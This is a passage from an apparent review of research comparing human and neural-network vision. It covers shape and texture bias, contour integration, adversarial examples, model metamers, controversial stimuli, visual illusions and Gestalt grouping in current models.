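In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues challenged the 2019 finding. They objected that a picture with conflicting shape and texture shows which cue a network follows, but not whether the other cue would have been enough by itself. They therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much performance dropped. If a network depends on texture, its performance should drop most when texture is suppressed. By this test, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depended mainly on local shape.

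This agrees with what VGG-19 did with the rearranged silhouettes. It also changes the contrast between people and these networks from shape versus texture to whole shapes versus pieces of shape. Suppressing cues has its own problem, because no operation removes exactly one cue. Blurring an image removes fine texture but also softens edges, and shuffling its pieces destroys the overall shape but also cuts through contours. The measured reliance on each cue therefore depends partly on how the experimenter removed it.

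The outcome of a conflict test also depends on the pictures. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 three-dimensional computer models of objects in ten categories, including elephants, mugs and telephones. The researchers rendered each model from 12 directions and covered every view with each of 100 textures, which produced 120,000 images. They made one version of these images with shading and another without it, in which only the outline conveyed shape.

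An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.56 on the flat images, compared with 0.22 on the 2019 pictures. One likely reason is that the 2019 method also spreads the false texture across the background, whereas the objects in the flat images stood on plain black. Training on repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's score from 0.22 to 0.81 on the 2019 pictures, but only from 0.56 to 0.58 on the flat images. The 2019 test pictures were also made by repainting, so much of the earlier gain may have come from practice with such pictures.

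Despite these scores, the networks were worse than people at recognizing shape. Cutler and colleagues tested three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers. On flat images, the networks' answers matched the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27%, on average. People got 87% right when asked to name the shape and 56% when asked to name the texture. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody can instruct these networks to attend to one cue. But even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, no network would have reached the human score for shape. Whether networks prefer texture therefore depends heavily on the test, but they had trouble with shape even on images where they didn't prefer texture.

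### The same parts in a different arrangement

Doshi and colleagues made a test that no network can pass by detecting local parts alone. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, each pair from the same 16 square tiles. The tiles might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The generator starts with noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, it estimates how to improve the picture in each order, and the procedure combines the two estimates.

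A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs.

A network that ignored the arrangement would have to give both pictures the same answer, so it could never get both right. Random guessing among the nine categories would succeed on one pair in 81. Moving the tiles also creates new edges where they meet, and a network might use those instead of the arrangement. To test for this, Doshi and colleagues ran BagNet, a convolutional network that combines evidence from many small regions without registering how they are arranged. The regions were large enough to straddle the joins, but BagNet still did no better than chance.

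Among the 86 trained models, scores ranged from almost nothing to nearly the human level, and networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs could be far apart:

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The configural shape score also differs from shape bias. Doshi and colleagues examined three methods that substantially raised shape bias: training on repainted photographs, training on images altered to make the network misclassify them, and turning off all but the most active units in each layer. These methods improved the configural score little or not at all. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

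The 2018 conclusion about global shape therefore does not extend to current vision models in general, since several of them can use the arrangement of parts without special training for the task. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. All the pictures imitate paintings in black on a grey background, and a network trained only on photographs may fail because it doesn't recognise objects in that style. The test is also small. The published percentages fit a total of 72 pairs, so each pair is worth 1.4 percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

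To see how DINOv2 managed the task, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information. The score dropped sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, most of all when the restriction applied to the middle layers. It hardly changed when each patch could draw only on more distant patches. Cutting the long-range connections lowered the score less in the ViT trained with labels, which suggests that it relied on them less.

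### Silhouettes and broken contours again

In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues found that neural networks did worse than people wherever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, even if the best models are almost as good as people at using the arrangement of parts. According to Südostschweiz's report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes with no internal structure. Some showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. In others, many small objects filled the frame, which preserved internal detail but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions.

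The two results are compatible because a network can be good at recognizing anagrams without being good at recognizing silhouettes. The tiles of an anagram contain internal details, such as an eye or the edge of an ear, and a network can succeed by registering where those details are relative to one another. A silhouette has no such details, so an observer has to recognize the object from its boundary alone.

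Broken outlines make an object's boundary hard to find. People can join separate, roughly aligned pieces of edge into one continuous line, an ability called contour integration. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognize objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. The test began with highly fragmented black-and-white versions of the objects. People were accurate even when few fragments remained, whereas most networks barely beat chance. Only networks trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy. The same group had reported the main results in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025).

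People also did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the contour than when they were dots without a direction. The networks that shared this advantage were better at the task, and the advantage grew with the size of the training set. The advantage is more informative than accuracy alone, because a network could recognise a fragmented banana just from the positions of the fragments. A benefit from their direction suggests that the network uses how they line up.

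### Shape in three dimensions

Shading and shadows provide information about shape that flat silhouettes leave out. When Cutler and colleagues used the shaded version of their images, the networks' shape answers rose from 35% to 46% on average and their texture answers fell from 27% to 19%. Shape bias increased from 0.56 to 0.70. People improved less, from 87% to 92%, but they had less room to improve.

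Shading might help an observer work out an object's three-dimensional form, or it might be just another surface pattern that makes the picture more like pictures the observer already knows. Cutler and colleagues reasoned that if people use shading to work out the form, it should help them most when the outline is uninformative, as when an elephant faces away and its trunk is out of sight. They divided the pictures into familiar views (from the front or side) and unfamiliar ones, and asked people to name the shapes.

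| | Familiar views | Unfamiliar views |
|---|---|---|
| People, outline only | 95% | 85% |
| People, with shading | 95% | 94% |
| Networks, average gain from shading | 12 points | 8 points |

Shading helped people only with unfamiliar views, whereas it helped networks more with familiar ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to build a three-dimensional description of the object, while networks use it as a surface pattern that is most useful in views common in their training photographs. The evidence about people is weaker than it looks, because they already scored 95% on familiar views without shading and had little room to improve.

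Another explanation involves no three-dimensional description in either case. An elephant's outline may be more ambiguous from behind, which would make any extra information more valuable. In reply, Cutler and colleagues trained a vision transformer further on their own images, with shape as the only useful cue. It then named more than 97% of the objects from every kind of view, with or without shading, so the outlines must have contained enough information for the network to identify them. But all the images came from the same 100 objects, and the final test included images from the training set, so the network could have learned those particular outlines. They might still be ambiguous to a person seeing the objects for the first time.

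Some networks are trained on several views of the same scene. From a set of pictures, they learn to predict things such as where the camera was and how far away the surfaces are. In 2026, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa reported that these multi-view models match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape perception. This is evidence against the broad suggestion by Cutler and colleagues that a structural description of an object's volume is probably beyond current networks. The experiments tested perception of objects' form and not naming, so it's unclear from this result whether such a model would call a cat with elephant skin a cat.

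### Training data, objective or architecture

Networks could differ from people in their use of shape because of the images they learn from, the task they train on or the way their parts are connected. Comparing ready-made networks seldom separates these causes. Of the five that Cutler and colleagues tested, for example, the least texture-biased was a standard vision transformer and the most texture-biased was SWIN, a transformer that at first relates image patches only within small windows. But the standard transformer's training also included about 300 times as many images, so the comparison can't show whether architecture caused the difference.

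BagNet's failure on the anagrams shows that architecture matters, since the network has no way to relate distant parts. Transformers can relate distant parts, but that is not enough to ensure success. The transformers that scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams have the same basic design, so the difference must come mostly from training. Networks do not seem to need feedback connections to join contours. *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025) describes experiments in which purely feedforward networks learned to link fragments into outlines. They did best when trained on gently curved examples, like the contours people detect most easily.

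A better way to isolate the effect of training images is to keep the network's design fixed and change only the images. *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception* (Lee, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this with faces. Networks trained further on photographs of faces could hardly recognise faces from geometry alone. Networks trained on textureless faces, where geometry was the only cue, readily transferred to faces with texture. Photographs contain easier cues than geometry, so a network can learn to identify the people in them without learning much about the shapes of their faces.

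*Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) takes the idea further by removing particular kinds of experience from the training data. The models were generic learning systems trained on the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks. They learned shape because they saw diverse views linked in time, as an animal does when it moves around an object. Separate photographs lack these links. The success of the multi-view models, which also learn from connected views, is consistent with this result, although their training task changed along with their data.

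The comparison of the two transformers in the anagram test leaves the same question open, because SigLIP learned from captions and the other from class labels, and their training images also differed. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to train one design on the same images with labels, with captions and with no text, then repeat the comparison on a second image collection.

An experiment by Cutler and colleagues bears more directly on the task. They froze all of their vision transformer's weights except those of the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer, and retrained that layer on images with shading, where texture did not predict the label. The network's accuracy on shape rose from 62% to 98% for images with shading and reached 83% for flat images. Reusing the same 100 objects probably inflated these figures. Still, the last layer can only reweight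 information that the earlier layers have extracted, so a good deal of information about shape must have been present before the retraining. Baker and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a network might contain shape information that its answers don't reveal.

Ordinary training may give shape information little weight because of the classes the network must learn. To classify ImageNet images, it has to tell a silky terrier from a soft-coated wheaten terrier, as well as a stingray from a hen. People also rely more on texture for fine distinctions like the one between the terriers, but in the shape experiments they only had to choose broad categories such as "bear" or "mug". Part of the measured difference may therefore arise because the networks were trained to make finer distinctions than the people were asked to make.

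## Images constructed to expose disagreement

The cue-conflict pictures and the anagrams each tested a difference that somebody already suspected. Researchers can also have a computer search for pictures on which a network and a person disagree, without guessing the difference in advance. The search is practical because anyone with a network's weights can calculate how its response would change if any pixel became slightly lighter or darker.

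Researchers use three main kinds of image to expose disagreement. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a model's answer changes while people see little or no difference. The change in answer shows that the model responds to something people mostly ignore. A model metamer is an image that a model represents almost exactly as it does another, though the two may look different to people. If people can't recognise the metamer, they rely on something the model doesn't use. A controversial stimulus is an image that makes two models give different answers. People's answers to it can show which is the better model of human vision.

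### Adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, a researcher takes a photograph that a network labels correctly, say of an elephant, and picks a wrong label, such as "clock". An algorithm then adjusts the pixels in small steps, each time in the direction that makes "clock" more probable. It looks for the image x′ that minimises

L(x′, clock), subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε,

where x is the original image, L is the network's loss for the label "clock", and ε is the most that any colour value may change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and ε is often only a few steps on that scale. In the best-known example, a perturbation too small for an ordinary image file to store changed a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

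People who notice the perturbation usually take it for noise. But many adversarial examples also fool networks with different designs or training images, which would be surprising if the perturbation only exploited an accident in one network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains this transfer by proposing that the perturbations contain patterns that really do help to tell the classes apart.

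Their definitions cover the case of two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the most damaging change allowed to each image:

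E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where the minimum runs over all allowed changes δ. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a feature f is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If small changes can spoil the match on only 10% of all images, 80% still match and the feature is robustly useful, with a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If small changes can spoil every match, the score is −1 and the feature is non-robust. Furriness might be a robust feature, and a faint pattern of pixels a non-robust one. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them because it rewards only usefulness.

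To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose labels look wrong to people, such as a dog labelled "cat". They chose a new class for each photograph, perturbed the photograph until a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

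| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row provides the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns dogs' visible features will classify ordinary dogs as cats, and its accuracy will fall below the 10% expected from guessing. The network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs. At least some adversarial errors therefore reflect real but fragile patterns in the data. Accuracy is higher with random labels, but those results are less conclusive because a perturbation may also push visible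 features slightly towards the new class. Gabriel Goh examined this effect and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy.

The same idea predicts which networks will be fooled by each other's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed relabelling, which they had made using a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set.

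Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that did not transfer between networks, and a network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile patterns are. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, which is a stronger test than predicting the labels in one collection of images.

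Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern, and that fragility is a fault only by the human standard for which images are alike. An explanation in terms of ears and tails would therefore leave out part of what the network uses. It is less clear whether the fragile patterns are properties of the objects, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that some may be artefacts.

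### Features that share neurons

A later account locates the weakness in how networks store features. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 features if each is to have a direction entirely of its own. It can hold many more if their directions overlap a little, which causes few problems as long as only a few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one feature slightly changes the readings of the others:

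reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where a is how active a feature is, v is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with the "clock" feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the "clock" reading, although none of the 100 has changed much. Photographs rarely activate features in such a combination, but an algorithm that adjusts pixels can find one.

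*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this account in small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training, which trains a network to respond correctly to perturbed inputs, reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in full-sized networks, so Gorton and Lewis used indirect measures on ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, as expected if features overlap less in them. In the last stage of the network, strongly perturbed images activated 2.8 times as many features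 as ordinary ones. These results are consistent with superposition contributing to adversarial vulnerability, but they can't establish how much of the vulnerability comes from it.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the overlap between features by narrowing the layer just before the output. When a simple artificial network had enough room to give every class its own direction, all 1,000 attempts to create an adversarial example failed. The researchers also compared separately trained copies of a network. When the training data led the copies to arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98% of adversarial examples transferred from one copy to another, compared with 5% when the arrangements varied freely.

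The results were less clear-cut in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When the layer before the output had only two dimensions, overlap between classes predicted the side effects of a perturbation well. For example, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The average correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Some perturbations still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap in the final layer can't be the only cause of vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient cause but not a necessary one.

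The two accounts differ over what the network learned from the mislabelled-looking photographs. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it learned faint patterns typical of cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations were combinations that activated useful features, perhaps including ones for ears and fur, through interference. A new network could learn from such combinations if it arranged its features similarly, and the transfer results make this plausible. If Gorton and Lewis are right, we may learn more from a perturbation about how networks store information than about cats.

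### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made perturbations to fool ten convolutional networks at once and tested whether they also worked on people. They had added a first layer to each network that blurred the image more towards its edges, as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which was visible but did not change what the picture showed. The control pictures used the same perturbation upside down, so it was equally strong but no longer lined up with the photograph.

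Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations influenced people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the controls. The perturbations may have covered details people needed, so this doesn't prove that people saw something cat-like in the perturbed dogs. In a version with cats and dogs and unlimited viewing time, people still made more errors on the perturbed pictures, 13.5% compared with 8.9%.

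In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the label a machine had given an image. Many of the images were "fooling images", synthetic patterns that resemble no familiar object but which a network labels with near certainty. In the hardest version, people chose among 48 labels, and about nine out of ten participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify even these images.

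That figure counts the participants who agreed with the network. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) recalculated the results and found that participants matched the network's label on about 10% of the images, when guessing would give 2%. A participant needed only two matches out of 48 to count as agreeing with the network, and by the same method 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted. None of the 335 participants matched the network on even half the images.

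Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial features to rule out labels. One image, which the network called "volcano", contained a fluorescent orange curve. "Volcano" is a good guess if the other options are a penguin and a keyboard, but a less obvious one if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. In a test with ten of the original images and four options for each, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% of the time when the other labels also fitted the image's visible features. Chance was 25%. In another experiment, they generated images like television static that networks labelled confidently, and people agreed with the networks no more often than chance.

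The experimenters chose the competing labels by eye to tempt people away from the network's answer, so some drop in agreement was to be expected. But the network had picked "volcano" with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 labels, including the tempting ones, which people could not do. Dujmović and colleagues also tested images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed, and people still seldom chose the networks' label when the alternatives were tempting. Coarser human eyesight could hide knowledge that people share with networks. In Firestone's terms, that would be a difference in performance, not competence. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason, because the same algorithm produced both images that people could interpret and images that they couldn't.

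Veerabadran and colleagues returned to photographs, with much smaller perturbations and no time limit. They showed people two differently perturbed versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a particular class, for example which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. In each of three experiments, with almost 400 participants apiece, people chose the picture the networks predicted more often than the 50% expected by chance, by an average of 3 to 7 percentage points.

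The most convincing of the three experiments showed people two versions of an image, for example one perturbed towards "sheep" and the other towards "chair". People tended to pick the first when asked about sheep and the second when asked about chairs, so they weren't just choosing the clearer or noisier picture. But the effect was far smaller than on networks. At the smallest perturbation, people's choices followed it on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the images.

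People are therefore slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that mislead networks, but give them far less weight than networks do. Veerabadran and colleagues probably also made agreement more likely by using several networks at once to create the perturbations, which selects patterns that different observers share. When the researchers compared perturbations from a transformer and a convolutional network, people reliably found the transformer's more convincing. The transformer's perturbations had stronger edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, which fits the human reliance on contours.

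### Model metamers

An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly so that the model gives a completely different answer. Model metamers are images that produce almost the same representation in a model, even though the images themselves can be completely different. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that people can't tell apart because they produce the same response in the eye.

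To make a metamer, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, passed a photograph through a network and recorded the activity at one layer. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced matching activity at that layer. In the feedforward networks they tested, each layer depends only on the one before it, so all later layers matched too, and the network gave both images the same label. Activity at earlier layers usually differed between the two images, since nothing required it to match.

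If a network has human-like vision, people should recognise the same object in its metamers as in the original images. The metamers need not look identical to the originals, since people can notice many differences that don't affect what an object is. Feather and colleagues therefore showed people the metamers and asked them to choose one of 16 categories for each one.

Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People found those from later layers progressively harder to recognise, and their performance was close to chance for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Four of the other five ranked first, second, fourth and eleventh at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, so a network can predict brain activity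 relatively well and still respond the same way to images that look obviously different to people. Networks trained on images without labels gave similar results. Training on repainted photographs didn't make the metamers any easier to recognise, although it had raised shape bias.

Feather and colleagues found that the metamers people failed to recognise also tended to be unrecognisable to networks other than the one they were made for. If all these networks ignored the same things, a metamer made for one should be recognisable to the others. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, rather than a general property of machine vision or a requirement of the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by matching an image to several networks at once, switching between them every few steps. The resulting late-layer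 metamers could look natural and recognisable, while those made from a single network were unrecognisable. Part of the improvement may come from the added constraints, since fewer images can match several networks than can match one.

### What adversarial training changes

For photographs, adversarial training replaces the usual loss with the worst loss that a small perturbation can cause:

minimise E[max L(x + δ, y)],

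where the maximum runs over the allowed perturbations δ and y is the correct label. The network therefore has to learn features that small perturbations can't easily reverse.

Adversarial training makes a network more like people in some respects. Every adversarially trained vision network that Feather and colleagues compared with a standard one had more recognisable metamers, although people still didn't fully recognise those from late layers. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar result for models of brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The small image changes that most affected a model's predictions followed brain-like directions only in adversarially trained models.

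Ilyas and colleagues had made similar images for another purpose. They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until a network's last internal layer responded as it did to a target photograph. With a standard network, the result tended to look like the starting photograph, but with an adversarially trained network it resembled the target. They then trained new networks, without adversarial training, on the images made with the adversarially trained network. These new networks were fairly robust, so robustness can come from the training images as well as the training method.

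Greater robustness does not by itself seem to make metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and recognisability (0.31). They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal maps, and the other began with filters modelled on V1. The first had much more recognisable metamers, even though the second was designed to imitate the brain. People recognised the metamers of standard networks better when the procedure for generating them also favoured smooth images, but still less well than those of adversarially trained networks.

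### Controversial stimuli

Two models can make the same predictions about ordinary photographs even if only one of them resembles human vision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) proposed generating images on which the models confidently disagree and asking people what they see. They used handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 classes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. People tended to agree with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with a standard one, but when two adversarially trained networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image. Classifiers that modelled what images of each class look like predicted people's answers better than those that modelled only the differences between classes.

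An unrecognisable image is a poor test of where people and networks draw the line between categories. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates object-like pictures, instead of adjusting pixels directly. For two classifiers f and g and two classes A and B, they minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x),

which is smallest when f is certain that image x shows an A and g is certain that it shows a B. The search tried 22 candidate images at a time, kept what worked, and continued for up to 500 rounds. With four adversarially trained networks and eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships, this produced 1,008 images. Sixty people judged a sixth of them each, choosing between the two classes with no time limit.

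Each network's classifications matched people's choices on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images made to set it against another network. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because every image made two networks disagree and whichever class a person chose matched exactly one of them. Scores near 50% therefore don't show that the networks' classifications are unrelated to what people see. But a network with human-like categories could still have scored well above 50%, with the others scoring lower. In a simulation where one network's predictions determined the human answers, that network reached about 86%. With real viewers, no network stood out, even on images that all ten viewers classified in the same way.

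The arithmetic doesn't affect networks that weren't used to make the images. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgements on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The networks agreed with each other on only 67.2%, about as often as they agreed with people. The more robust networks agreed with people no more often than the rest did.

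Adversarial training can make metamers more recognisable without producing human-like categories because it controls the answer only in a small neighbourhood around each training image, which in these networks meant changes of up to 4 steps out of 255. An image halfway between a lion and a race car is far outside these neighbourhoods, so the training doesn't determine which side of the boundary it should fall on. Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers might do better. The study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte provides some evidence for this, and Imagen's human-like errors provide weaker evidence, given the blurring results.

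### What these images imply about ordinary ones

Searching for disagreement finds the worst cases among a very large number of possible images, so it can prove that a difference exists but not that it is common. Reznik and colleagues found that agreement between people and the same four networks rose to between 64.6% and 72.0% on images made to divide other networks. Metamers from late layers are even further from everyday experience. Two observers could agree about every photograph in a collection and still disagree about patterns of static, because neither has needed to learn what static should look like. A network that labels static "penguin" is a poor theory of human vision, but that may not matter to an engineer if the network will never be given static.

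The comparison is also uneven because researchers can search for weaknesses in a particular network but not in a particular person's vision. Reznik and colleagues cite Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each brain may have its own adversarial examples, which nobody has found because nobody can optimise an image against an individual brain. Human vision may therefore be less stable than it appears.

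Non-robust features help networks classify ordinary photographs, so a network may rely on them even when it and a person give the same correct answer.

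## Illusions, grouping and geometry in current models

A machine may be right about a visual illusion that fools people. The two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure are equally long, but the line with fins that spread outwards looks longer than the line with fins that fold back over it like arrowheads. Measuring the lines doesn't make them look equal. Watanabe (2026) points out in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* that this persistence is why illusions are informative about perception and not just about judgement. A systematic error also narrows down how the visual system could work, since any correct account of human vision has to produce the same error. A network that correctly reports equal lines may therefore measure length better than a person does but be a worse model of human vision.

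### An illusion of position

After people watch steady motion, a stationary object looks slightly displaced in the opposite direction. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) used this motion aftereffect to separate where an object is in an image from where it appears to be. Twenty-two people watched stripes drift left or right for 30 seconds, and later for 3 seconds at a time to renew the effect. They then saw an object, such as a bear or a chair, for 100 milliseconds and clicked where they thought its centre had been. Over 40 images, the clicks shifted 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion, a difference of 0.33 degrees.

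The researchers also recorded neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. They trained a linear decoder to read an object's position from the activity before the stripes appeared, then applied the same decoder to activity recorded afterwards. The decoded positions differed by 0.84 degrees between leftward and rightward motion, in the same direction as people's clicks. Most of the difference came from rightward motion, and the shift after leftward motion was not statistically significant.

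An ordinary feedforward network can't show this illusion because it keeps no trace of earlier images. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore made the units of five image networks respond less and less over time, at rates measured in macaque neurons. They also showed the stripes to SlowFast and ConvRNN, two networks that process sequences of images. No network's decoded positions shifted by more than 0.02 degrees. The positions did shift when the researchers worked out how the stripes had changed the macaque activity and applied the same change to network features. Network features can therefore represent the illusion, but this doesn't show that a network could learn it, because the change came from recordings that already contained it.

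Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports that the study appeared in *Current Biology* and presents the illusion as a new benchmark for AI vision. The illusion is a good benchmark for models of the primate brain, but a robot that has to pick up the object is better off not experiencing it.

Some networks reproduce other illusions. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, found illusory motion in a network that had learned to predict the next frame of a video. The magazine Nautilus describes a newer network from the same Japanese institute, also trained to predict the next image, that reproduces the colours people see in Benham's top, a spinning black-and-white disc. None of the networks in the position experiment had learned by predicting the next image, so prediction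 may be what they lacked. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, gives this idea some support. Among the video networks in that study, predictive ones corresponded most closely to the macaque inferior temporal cortex. But even they did not reproduce how cortical responses shift over time from depending mostly on an object's appearance to representing its motion regardless of appearance.

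### Grouping by colour and shape

Gestalt psychologists studied how people organise what they see into wholes. For example, people group marks of the same colour and see an incomplete shape as complete. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on four such tasks, using human data from earlier studies. The models were 15 image encoders and 30 vision-language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

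Athreya and Malladi's most informative task was naming 80 black silhouettes from 16 options, because it let them compare models with ten people on both accuracy and error consistency, which measures how much two observers tend to get the same images wrong. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people were on average, but only four of them were as consistent with people's errors as two people were with each other's.

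| | Accuracy on silhouettes | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.2% | 0.22 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |

Differences in accuracy limit some of these scores, but they can't explain all the variation in scores, because ViT-B/16 and GPT-5.5 were equally accurate and had very different error consistency. With only 80 pictures, the order of models with similar scores means little.

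These results seem to conflict with the finding by Kato, He and colleagues that networks do worse than people on silhouettes, possibly because the observers here had only 16 categories to choose from. A simple classifier fitted to other silhouettes from the same collection also helped the image encoders. Athreya and Malladi call the task a test of closure, the completion of incomplete shapes, but a filled silhouette has an unbroken outline, so there is little to complete. The broken outlines used to study contour integration test closure more directly.

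In the second task, models saw three coloured marks and chose the one least like the others. GPT-5.4 Pro agreed with people's judgements on 77% of trials, and the standard GPT-5.4 on 45%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35%, which a model could achieve by always choosing the same position. The third task replaced the marks with photographs of objects. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56%, but people's choices matched the consensus 86% of the time on a retest.

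The fourth task was to count the colours in a scatterplot. People can separate about 6 to 12 colour groups, but no family of models showed a similar limit. BEiT, an encoder trained only on images, had the best score, with 93% of counts correct, but the worst score on silhouettes. A model can therefore resemble people on one kind of grouping and not on another.

### Quadrilaterals and simple drawings

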